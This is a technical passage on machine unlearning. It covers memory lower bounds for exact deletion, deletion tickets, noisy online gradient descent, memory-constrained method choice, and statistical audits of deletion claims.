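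### Linear classifiers and the number of deletions

Linear classifiers, which use a flat boundary to divide the feature space into two half-spaces, have unbounded eluder dimension, so unlimited exact deletion requires storing on the order of n bits for a dataset of n items. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* describes this as storing the entire dataset, which overstates the bound, since n items with d features usually take far more than n bits.

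The learner can store less if it only has to handle up to k deletions. If no linear classifier fits the data, then some group of at most d + 2 items cannot be fit either. A single deletion can restore a fit only by removing an item from that group, so for k = 1 the learner needs to store at most d + 2 items. For larger k, it removes each of these items in turn and looks for another group that no linear classifier fits, which gives at most (d + 2)^k sets of deletions to store.

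Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable. For k between 2 and d − 1, exact deletion can require storing at least (d choose k) − 1 bits, where (d choose k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d features.

A small example shows where this number comes from. The data have four features and include a 1-labelled item at each of the four points where one feature is 1 and the others are 0. These points form six pairs, and for each pair a secret bit decides whether the data also include a 0-labelled item at the midpoint.

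Deleting the 1-labelled items for features 1 and 2 leaves those for features 3 and 4. If there is a 0-labelled item halfway between these two, no linear classifier can fit the data. Otherwise, the weights (−2, −2, 1, 1) fit it, because every other midpoint involves feature 1 or 2 and is correctly classified as 0. One request for two deletions therefore reveals one of the six bits.

With 100 features, the bound is about 4,950 bits for two deletions and 75 million for five, while the classifier has about 100 weights. The worst-case datasets are large, with up to d + (d choose k) items for d features and k deletions. When the items are independent draws from a distribution, the bound still grows with k, but somewhat more slowly.

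### Giving users tickets

Ghazi and colleagues also let users hold some of the information the learner would otherwise store. Each user receives a small ticket and returns it with any deletion request.

Suppose a learner must report the lowest position in its data, and the positions are 3, 7 and 12. Each ticket contains the next higher position, so the owner of 3 has a ticket with 7 on it and the owner of 7 has one with 12. If both withdraw their data, the learner can follow their tickets from 3 to 7 to 12 without having stored the full list.

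Several people may share a position, so the learner also has to know whether any of them remain after deletions. Writing the number of people there on each ticket takes about log n bits, but the tickets can be much smaller. Two people at one position each get the symbol A, three people get A, B and B, and four people all get B. None of these collections contains another, so the returned symbols show whether everyone has left. For example, if two people return A and A, nobody remains, while any other pair means that someone does. The same idea works for any number of people, with tickets whose size grows extremely slowly with n. Ghazi and colleagues prove that the tickets and the central storage cannot both stay at a constant size.

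The table compares central storage with ticket size for thresholds on a line with N positions, and omits constants and this very slow growth. With tickets, the learner itself stores only on the order of log N bits.

| Task | Storage without tickets | Size of each ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a threshold fits | min(n, N) | log N |
| Return a threshold with the fewest errors | min(n, N) | log N · (log N + log n) |
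| Return a threshold when one fits | log N · log n | nearly constant |

More generally, tickets work when the learner can summarize groups of items and merge the summaries. The learner arranges the items as the leaves of a binary tree, and each person's ticket holds the summary of every branch that joins the path from their item to the root. With eight items, the fifth person's ticket holds summaries of items 1 to 4, of item 6, and of items 7 and 8. With a million items, each ticket holds about 20 summaries.

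Even with tickets, the class with a small Littlestone dimension still requires either the tickets or the central storage to grow almost linearly with n. For linear classifiers with k deletions, tickets reduce the lower bound only by a factor of about d.

Tickets also fit poorly with a stream. In the example, the fifth ticket depends on items 6 to 8, which arrive after item 5, so the learner would have to keep sending out new tickets. A ticket can also contain someone else's data, which is why Ghazi and colleagues suggest encrypting it. If the owner of 7 withdraws, the owner of 3 still holds a ticket with a 7 on it. The ticket guarantee covers only a single deletion request, so it does not address this leftover data.

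### When the model is the only storage

In forget-only deletion, the model must contain everything the learner needs to carry out the deletion. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* shows that forget-only deletion is impossible if two datasets produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion.

For a hard-margin support vector machine, the trained model and the deleted item are not always enough to compute the retrained model. This linear classifier chooses the shortest weight vector w for which y·wᵀx is at least 1 for every item, where the label y is +1 or −1. Suppose one dataset contains the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0), another contains (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.4), and all labels are +1. Both give w = (5, 5), because the shared point alone determines the answer. If that point is deleted, retraining gives (2.5, 0) for the first dataset and (0, 2.5)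 for the second. A deletion step that receives only the model and the deleted item has the same input in both cases, so it cannot return the right answer for both.

The two answers are about 3.5 apart. Dividing every feature by 10 multiplies that distance by 10. Because features can be arbitrarily small, the distance has no upper limit, and no fixed amount of noise can give a finite guarantee for all datasets. Limiting the length of w would bound the distance, but the learner would still need enough noise to cover the worst case.

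The paper also measures how many bits about the data a model must contain. One example is a learner that returns the lowest position labelled 1. If N positions are divided into n equal blocks, and each block has one item labelled 1 at a random position, the learner's output carries log(N/n) bits about the data. To support deleting up to k items, where k is at most n/2, the learner must also be able to return the next k positions. These positions are independent, so the model must contain on the order of k log(N/n) bits. With about a million positions, 1,024 items and 100 exact deletions, that is about 1,000 bits, compared with 10 for ordinary learning.

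The binary-search learner would need only about 240 bits on the same data, for any number of deletions. This is consistent with the bound because the learner's retrained model is always one of the few thresholds it has already tried. A designer who can choose the learning algorithm may therefore need much less storage.

Even ridge regression must store more than its coefficients to delete items exactly. Suppose each item belongs to one category, has a target of +1 or −1, and affects only that category's coefficient. For a category with n items, the coefficient is the sum of their targets divided by (λ + n). If half the targets are +1 and half are −1, the coefficient is zero whatever n is. With λ = 1, deleting one +1 item should change it to −0.5 if n was 2, −0.25 if n was 4, and about −0.17 if n was 6. The learner cannot determine the right value from the coefficient alone, but it can with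 the matrix used for exact removal, which contains the count.

### Why OGD with noise can use so little memory

OGD with deletion noise needs to store only its model and the round number because, with strongly convex losses, a late deletion barely changes the reference model. Modest noise then makes the possible retrained models hard to tell apart, so the learner doesn't need to identify the right one. In the yes-or-no tasks, by contrast, one deletion can reverse the answer, and the reference run adds no noise to that answer.

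The hidden-string attack fails against such a learner. Suppose the numbers in the guessing game are secret bits, and the receiver deletes all but one of them. The model can then be wrong by nearly 1, so at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the classical rule requires noise with σ of about 9.7. With that much noise, even someone observing the reference run would guess the remaining bit correctly at most about 52% of the time. The learner can satisfy the certificate without storing the bit, but the model is then useless. Adding noise saves memory but reduces accuracy, and the loss of accuracy is small only while the deletions are a small share of a long stream.

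The bound in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* shows the same tradeoff and depends on the probability that noise changes the returned model. In the threshold example, with a Rényi bound of 0.5 at order α = 2, a 15% chance of a change lowers the required information from 10 bits per deletion to about 4. If the chance is above about 61%, the bound doesn't require the learner to store any information. Gaussian noise on real-valued parameters changes the model every time, so this argument sets no minimum storage for noisy OGD.

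### Training on a few selected items

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* reduces memory by changing the reference run. The new reference run trains only on a subset of the items, fixed before anyone requests deletion, with the deleted items removed. After a deletion, everything the learner stores must look as it would after that run. This protects against an attacker who sees all the stored data but knows nothing about the items the learner discarded. The usual definition also protects against an attacker who knows every item that nobody asked to delete, including those the learner discarded.

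The paper applies this to linear classification. It assumes that the average label, with labels of +1 and −1, is a linear function of the features. Over T rounds, the learner maintains the same matrix A as ridge regression. It requests an item's label, and keeps the item, only if

xᵀA⁻¹x > T^(−κ)

where κ is a setting between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is large when the learner has kept few similar items. For example, take 10,000 rounds, κ = 0.5, and a single feature that always equals 1. If A starts at 1, the learner keeps the first 99 items and discards the rest.

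To delete a kept item, the learner subtracts that item's contribution from its sums, as in ridge regression. Deleting a discarded item requires no work. The selection rule ignores labels, and removing an item can only make the remaining kept items look more unusual, so they would all pass the test again. Deletion therefore gives exactly the same result as a run on the remaining kept items.

Deletion is not exact relative to a run on the whole stream, because if one of the 99 items had never arrived, the learner would have kept the next item instead. The paper argues that an attacker could not know about that next item, but the person who contributed it does. If that person also knows the rule and sees the 98 stored items, they can infer that somebody withdrew. With more features, they may also learn roughly what the deleted item looked like, because the learner must have discarded their item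 for being similar to one it had already kept.

The new definition also resolves the earlier impossibility for support vector machines, but the learners can lose information about the remaining data. In that example, both could keep only the point (0.1, 0.1). After its deletion, both return w = 0 and retain no information from the other point.

The number of label requests, and therefore of kept items, is of order dT^κ log T. The excess classification error of the final model is at most of order

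(S log T + log(1/δ′)) / (T − B − S)

Here S is the number of kept items, δ′ is the allowed probability of failure, and B is the number of items that even the best classifier labels with low confidence because they lie within a margin m of the boundary. A regret bound for the selection phase determines m. Deletions start only after the last round, so the analysis gives no regret bound for a stream with deletions along the way.

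The error bound holds for up to about m²T^κ/(d log T · log(1/δ′)) deletions of kept items. A larger κ raises this limit, but it also makes the learner keep more items, so more requests affect the model. If everyone is equally likely to withdraw, the two effects cancel, and the total number of deletions covered is of order

m²T/(d² log² T · log(1/δ′))

multiplied by the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. With a million rounds, ten features, m = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.05, the displayed expression is only about 4, ignoring constants. Deletion remains exact in the paper's sense beyond that point, but the accuracy guarantee no longer applies. In the paper's experiments, the method was faster and used less memory than retraining and two other deletion methods, with comparable accuracy.

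### A lower bound on accuracy

Deletion can also reduce accuracy when storage is unlimited. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* lets the deletion step read the whole dataset. The n items are independent draws, and an adversary who has seen them chooses up to k to delete. For fixed L and μ, the smallest achievable excess loss on new items is of order

1/n + (k/n)² e^(−2ε/(d + 2))

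up to a factor of the condition number. The first term is the usual error from having only n items, and the second is the price of deletion.

With a million items and 10,000 deletions, the first term is 0.000001 and k²/n² is 0.0001, so deletion can dominate the error. Loosening the certificate hardly helps, because with 1,000 parameters, halving the second term requires an ε of about 347, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Allowing a positive δ of up to 0.2 does not improve the rate either. So for a model of this size and any useful ε, retraining is essentially as accurate as any method can be.

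This result doesn't imply a lower bound on regret, because accuracy and regret are measured against different comparators. Suppose a stream contains 500,000 zeros and 500,000 ones from a fair coin, and the owners of 10,000 ones withdraw. The mean of the remaining numbers is about 0.495. A learner that guesses 0.495 has excess loss on new coin flips, since the best guess for those is still 0.5. The regret comparator also moves to 0.495, so the shift adds no regret. The accuracy bound also applies only to a single model published after one batch of deletions, not to the losses over a whole stream. The paper leaves open what accuracy is possible when storage or computation is limited.

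## Choosing and checking a method under a memory limit

In this example, a linear model has d = 10,000 parameters and learns from a stream of n = 1,000,000 items, each with 10,000 nonzero features. At four bytes per number, one item takes 40 kB, the same as the model. The table gives rough storage and arithmetic for each method, ignoring constant factors. The middle column covers learning and any preparation for deletion.

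| Method | Storage | Operations over the stream | Operations per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGD with noise, or restarting | 40 kB | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ or none |
| Private learner | 0.8 MB | 10¹⁰ | none |
| Online L-BFGS, ten pairs | 0.84 MB | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| OGD with replay of the last 100 items | 4.1 MB | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| Newton step | 400 MB | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |
| Jackknife, or exact removal in ridge regression | 400 MB | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ |
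| One stored vector per item | 40 GB | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Replay of the whole stream | 40 GB | 10¹⁰ | up to 10¹⁰ |

Storing only half of a symmetric matrix reduces 400 MB to 200 MB.

Replay takes about nd operations and a Newton step takes about d³, so replay needs fewer operations whenever n is below d². In this example it needs 100 times fewer, and it is exact. The jackknife deletes 100 times faster than replay, but its preparation takes as much arithmetic as 10,000 replays. Preparing stored vectors takes as much as 500,000 replays, so half of all users would have to withdraw before that method saved any work overall.

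Preparing the vectors also takes extra memory, because *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* keeps the model from every training update until the vectors are ready. Its logistic regression test used 15 passes in batches of 32. With those settings, a million items would produce about 470,000 models, which would take up another 19 GB.

### A microcontroller and a server

The RP2040, the microcontroller on the Raspberry Pi Pico board, has 264 kB of working memory. The OGD model and one incoming item take 80 kB, so OGD with noise and restarting both fit. L-BFGS needs 80 kB for each curvature pair and 40 kB for its working vector, so only one pair fits. A replay window would hold about four items. The private learner and all the methods below it in the table do not fit.

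The same chip can delete items exactly from a ridge regression if the model is small enough. With 300 features, half of the symmetric matrix takes 180 kB. Designers of small devices should therefore check whether 300 well-chosen features would be enough before accepting an approximate method with 10,000.

Every method in the table fits on a server with 64 GB, although the data and the stored vectors don't fit at the same time, so memory no longer decides the choice. The Newton step and the jackknife are ruled out because their formulas assume the model is at the minimizer, and an OGD model usually isn't. The preparation that stored vectors require rules them out too. Online L-BFGS has no valid certificate except through replay.

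The remaining option is to replay the data. Saving the model every 10,000 rounds takes only 4 MB, and a deletion then requires at most 10,000 more gradients than the number of rounds since the item arrived. If the law forbids keeping the raw data, the server has the same choices as the microcontroller, and it can also use the private learner or, for squared error, exact removal.

### Costs that the tables leave out

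**Arrival rounds.** Hu and colleagues calculate the noise from the round u in which the deleted item arrived. Storing a million round numbers takes 4 MB, 100 times as much as the model. With strongly convex losses and steps 1/(μt), the learner doesn't need the round numbers of items that arrive after round (β + μ)/(2μ), because their residual is at most L/(μτ) regardless of u. Earlier steps are too long for this bound to hold. With fixed steps, or with losses that are only convex, the noise still depends on u. The learner can then give each user a signed receipt with the round number, since that number, unlike a stored vector, never changes.

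Signed receipts also help guard against false deletion requests. Noise-based deletion doesn't need the item, so without some proof that the item existed, anyone could degrade the model by sending such requests.

The designer must know the constants L, β and μ before the stream starts. If 10,000 features can each be as large as 1, the curvature of the squared error can reach 20,000. Scaling every item to length at most 1 avoids this. For logistic regression with a penalty of μ = 0.01 and parameter vectors no longer than 10, scaling gives L = 1.1 and β = 0.26. Estimating these constants from the stream is risky because the deleted item may have set the estimate. Hu and colleagues offer a version of OGD that adapts its steps to past gradient lengths, but its guarantee assumes that those lengths are public.

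**Rounding.** The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but two runs with slightly different models round differently. If the parameters are around 0.01 and the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, four-byte arithmetic can leave the runs about 0.00002 apart after a million learning rounds. This is five times the bound of 0.000004 for L = 2 and μ = 0.5. Eight-byte numbers fix this but increase the model's size to 80 kB.

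Exact removal, the Newton step, the jackknife and the Memory Pair all need the deleted item, so either the user resubmits the same 40 kB of data or the learner keeps everyone's data.

The right to erasure does not limit the number of deletion requests, so a method with a fixed privacy budget, such as the Memory Pair, needs a fallback for when the budget runs out. On a small device, the fallback is to restart learning from scratch.

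### When noise costs less than a restart

OGD with noise and restarting need the same memory, so regret has to decide between them. Suppose the learner plans for k deletions and gives each an equal share of the privacy budget. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a deletion in round τ then needs

σ ≈ 9.7√k · L/(μτ)

In the standard OGD analysis, this noise adds dσ²μτ/2 to the regret bound. With L = 2, μ = 0.5 and 10,000 parameters, that is about 3.8 million × k/τ. A restart followed by another million rounds adds about 59, so noise adds less than a restart only when τ is above roughly 64,000 × k. After a million rounds, that allows up to about 15 deletions in total. The threshold on τ is proportional to d, so with 100 parameters it falls to roughly 640 × k.

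The age of the deleted item does not matter here, but it does with fixed steps. With a step of 0.01 and μ = 0.5, each update shrinks the residual by a factor of 0.995. An item can leave a residual of 0.02 when it arrives, which falls below 0.000001 after 2,000 rounds. Deleting an old item therefore takes almost no noise, but the noise needed to delete a recent one would ruin the model.

If the losses are only convex, the residual is not guaranteed to shrink. With step sizes of D/(L√t), even the newest item in a million-round stream can leave a residual of 0.001D. Noise large enough to hide that residual moves a 10,000-parameter model by about 0.97D, nearly the full width of the allowed set, so the learner may as well restart.

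### Checking the steps and the noise on paper

The easiest check is to compare the learner's steps with those in the proof. Hu and colleagues' noise-based method fails this check for the same reason as the regret proof of their active method. Their formula for the noise assumes that every round after the item's arrival shrinks the residual by the contraction factor γ = (β − μ)/(β + μ), which requires steps of length 2/(β + μ). But the certificate allows any step up to half that length, and the regret theorem uses steps of length 1/(μt), so the formula gives too little noise.

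In the guessing game, where γ is zero, the formula adds no noise for deleting the 0.8 after round 5, although the residual is 0.12. For an item in the one-feature regression that arrives in round 1,000 and is deleted in round 1,100, the formula assumes that the residual has shrunk by a factor of about 10²², but the steps guarantee only a 9% reduction. The published certificate for noise-based OGD is therefore false with these steps, though the bound L/(μτ) fixes it.

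The noise must then cover the largest residual the proof allows. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (Stewart, 2025) gives an algorithm for the Memory Pair that scales the noise to the length of the deletion step, although the accompanying text uses a fixed upper bound. Suppose the numbers in the guessing game are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The current model is their mean, 0.6, so the gradient for the second number is zero. When that number's owner withdraws, the algorithm takes no step and adds no noise, but the reference run ends at 0.52.

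The algorithm in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* calculates σ as a standard deviation but then writes the noise covariance as σI instead of the correct σ²I. If σ is 0.0001, code that follows this literally adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

### Replaying a short stream

A test run can catch errors that checking the algebra misses. The learner is run twice with the noise off, once on a stream of perhaps 1,000 rounds with one deletion and once with that item skipped. If the distance between the two models exceeds the assumed bound in any round after the deletion, the bound is wrong. The five-number guessing game already shows such a violation for the printed version of noise-based OGD.

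The test data should be as unfavourable as the assumptions allow. In the one-feature regression with steps 1/(μt), suppose an item arrives in round 1,000. By round 2,000, a sixteenth of its influence remains if every later feature is 1, but half remains if every later feature is 0.5. A test using only the stream of 1s would therefore pass a bound that is eight times too low.

Checking a learner that stores more than its parameters requires comparing the rest of its state too. For L-BFGS, Stewart compares the parameters, the curvature memories and the next update directions separately. Comparing only the parameters can be misleading, because with ten pairs they came closest to the reference run while the difference between the curvature memories kept growing. If the certificate covers everything stored, the raw pairs also need checking.

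The comparison with the reference run should begin at the deletion, because a check made only at the end can pass a method that does no unlearning. On Stewart's quadratic streams, a learner that took no action on the deletion request ended only 0.000004 from the reference run.

### Auditing a deletion claim as a hypothesis test

A statistical attack comes last because it needs many runs. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (July 2026) turns such an attack into a hypothesis test. The auditor divides a pool of data into m batches, secretly picks half of them, trains on the picked batches and the retained data, and then runs the deletion method on the picked batches. The auditor then guesses from the resulting model alone which batches were trained on and deleted and which were never used. The auditor knows the algorithm, the initial model and the order of the data, but not the random noise.

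If deletion were perfect, an auditor guessing which of two batches had been chosen would be right half the time. A guarantee with δ = 0 limits how far the auditor can exceed that rate, so enough correct guesses refute it. The result for each batch is within ε of retraining, so the two results can be up to 2ε apart, and ε = 0.5 allows a success rate of at most 73%. If the auditor is right in 90 of 100 runs, the claim can be rejected with far less than a 5% chance of error.

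The researchers tested an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The numbers in the table are lower bounds on ε at 95% confidence. In the "random" column, the deleted images were a random sample. In the next column, they came from largely different classes than the retained images.

| Deletion method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
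|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on deleted data, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Certified parameter clipping with noise | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

An ε of 142.5 gives no meaningful protection. The Newton-style method has a proof for convex losses, but the classifier's loss is not convex. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the bound on ε from 142.5 to 0.20, but it also reduced test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

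The contrast between certified and uncertified methods is less sharp than it looks in the table. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, the auditor made guesses on about 3,000 of 4,500 single images. For parameter clipping, which is certified, it used six batches and 100 runs. Under the paper's formula, even an auditor that is always right could report a bound of no more than about 3.2 with that setup. Rewind-to-delete, another certified method, returns to an earlier saved model and trains it on the retained data. It also had small bounds, but the classifier it started from was only about 4% accurate, so there was little information to leak.

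The test also assumes δ = 0, but Gaussian noise has no finite ε in that case because the probability ratio grows without limit in the tails. A high bound is therefore strong evidence of poor deletion, but it doesn't formally refute an (ε, δ) certificate. With thousands of batches, the test has no power if it allows even δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

For an online learner, a simpler test from the paper's convex experiments avoids both the doubling of ε and the restriction on δ. It compares many noisy runs of the learner with many noisy runs of the reference, and an attacker guesses which is which. If FP and FN are upper confidence limits on the attacker's two error rates, then

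ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN)

When both limits are 0.2, this gives 1.39, which refutes a certificate with ε = 0.5. If the certificate covers all the outputs after the deletion, the attacker should see all of them. Each run of the image classifier took 45 minutes to an hour on a graphics card, but 10,000 runs of the linear model on a 1,000-round stream take about ten times the arithmetic of one pass over the full stream.

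### Why passing an attack proves nothing

A certificate must hold for every dataset, deleted item and set of outputs, so one successful attack is enough to refute it. A failed attack shows only that this attacker found no counterexample on this data with this many runs.

Suppose a learner adds noise with σ = 3r, less than half of the 7.0r it needs at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The best attacker can tell the two runs apart only 57% of the time, and the certificate allows about 62%, so the learner passes this test even though it violates its certificate. An attack on rare outputs could expose the violation, but it would take thousands of runs.

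In the convex experiments in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, the audit's lower bounds on ε were far below the certified values. For a Newton step certified at ε = 50, the audit gave a lower bound of only 1.47 on an example built to be difficult. On a logistic loss, it gave 0 because the actual residual was about 0.003% of the theorem's bound. A low audit result can come from a large safety margin like this or from a weak attack, and the audit doesn't show which.

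Tests that only query a model are even easier to fool. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang (2026) taught language models invented facts, then screened the models after deletion across 45 combinations of model and random seed. The screen rejected a planted bad model in all 45 and accepted a properly retrained one in 44. But the crude trick of lowering the model's raw scores for the deleted answers by a fixed amount passed the full set of query tests in 12 of the 45. Yang therefore treats the screen as a way to reject bad methods, not as a certificate of unlearning.

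### A decision table

The table applies only to methods that have passed the checks on paper and in replay. The limit of τ/(6.4d) deletions comes from the comparison with restarting, so it changes with L, μ and the privacy target.

| Loss | Memory | Number of deletions | Age of deleted items | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error with a ridge penalty | d²/2 numbers | any | any | Exact removal |
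| Any | the whole stream | any | any | Replay from a saved model |
| Any | a window of recent items | any | still in the window | Replay of the window |
| Strongly convex, steps 1/(μt) | the model | up to τ/(6.4d) | any | OGD with noise |
| Strongly convex, steps 1/(μt) | the model | more than τ/(6.4d) | any | Restart |
| Strongly convex, fixed steps | the model and arrival rounds | limit set in advance | old enough for the residual to fade | OGD with noise |
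| Convex only, or not convex | the model | any | any | Restart |
| Convex, with earlier published models to protect | d log T numbers | limit set in advance | any | Private learner |
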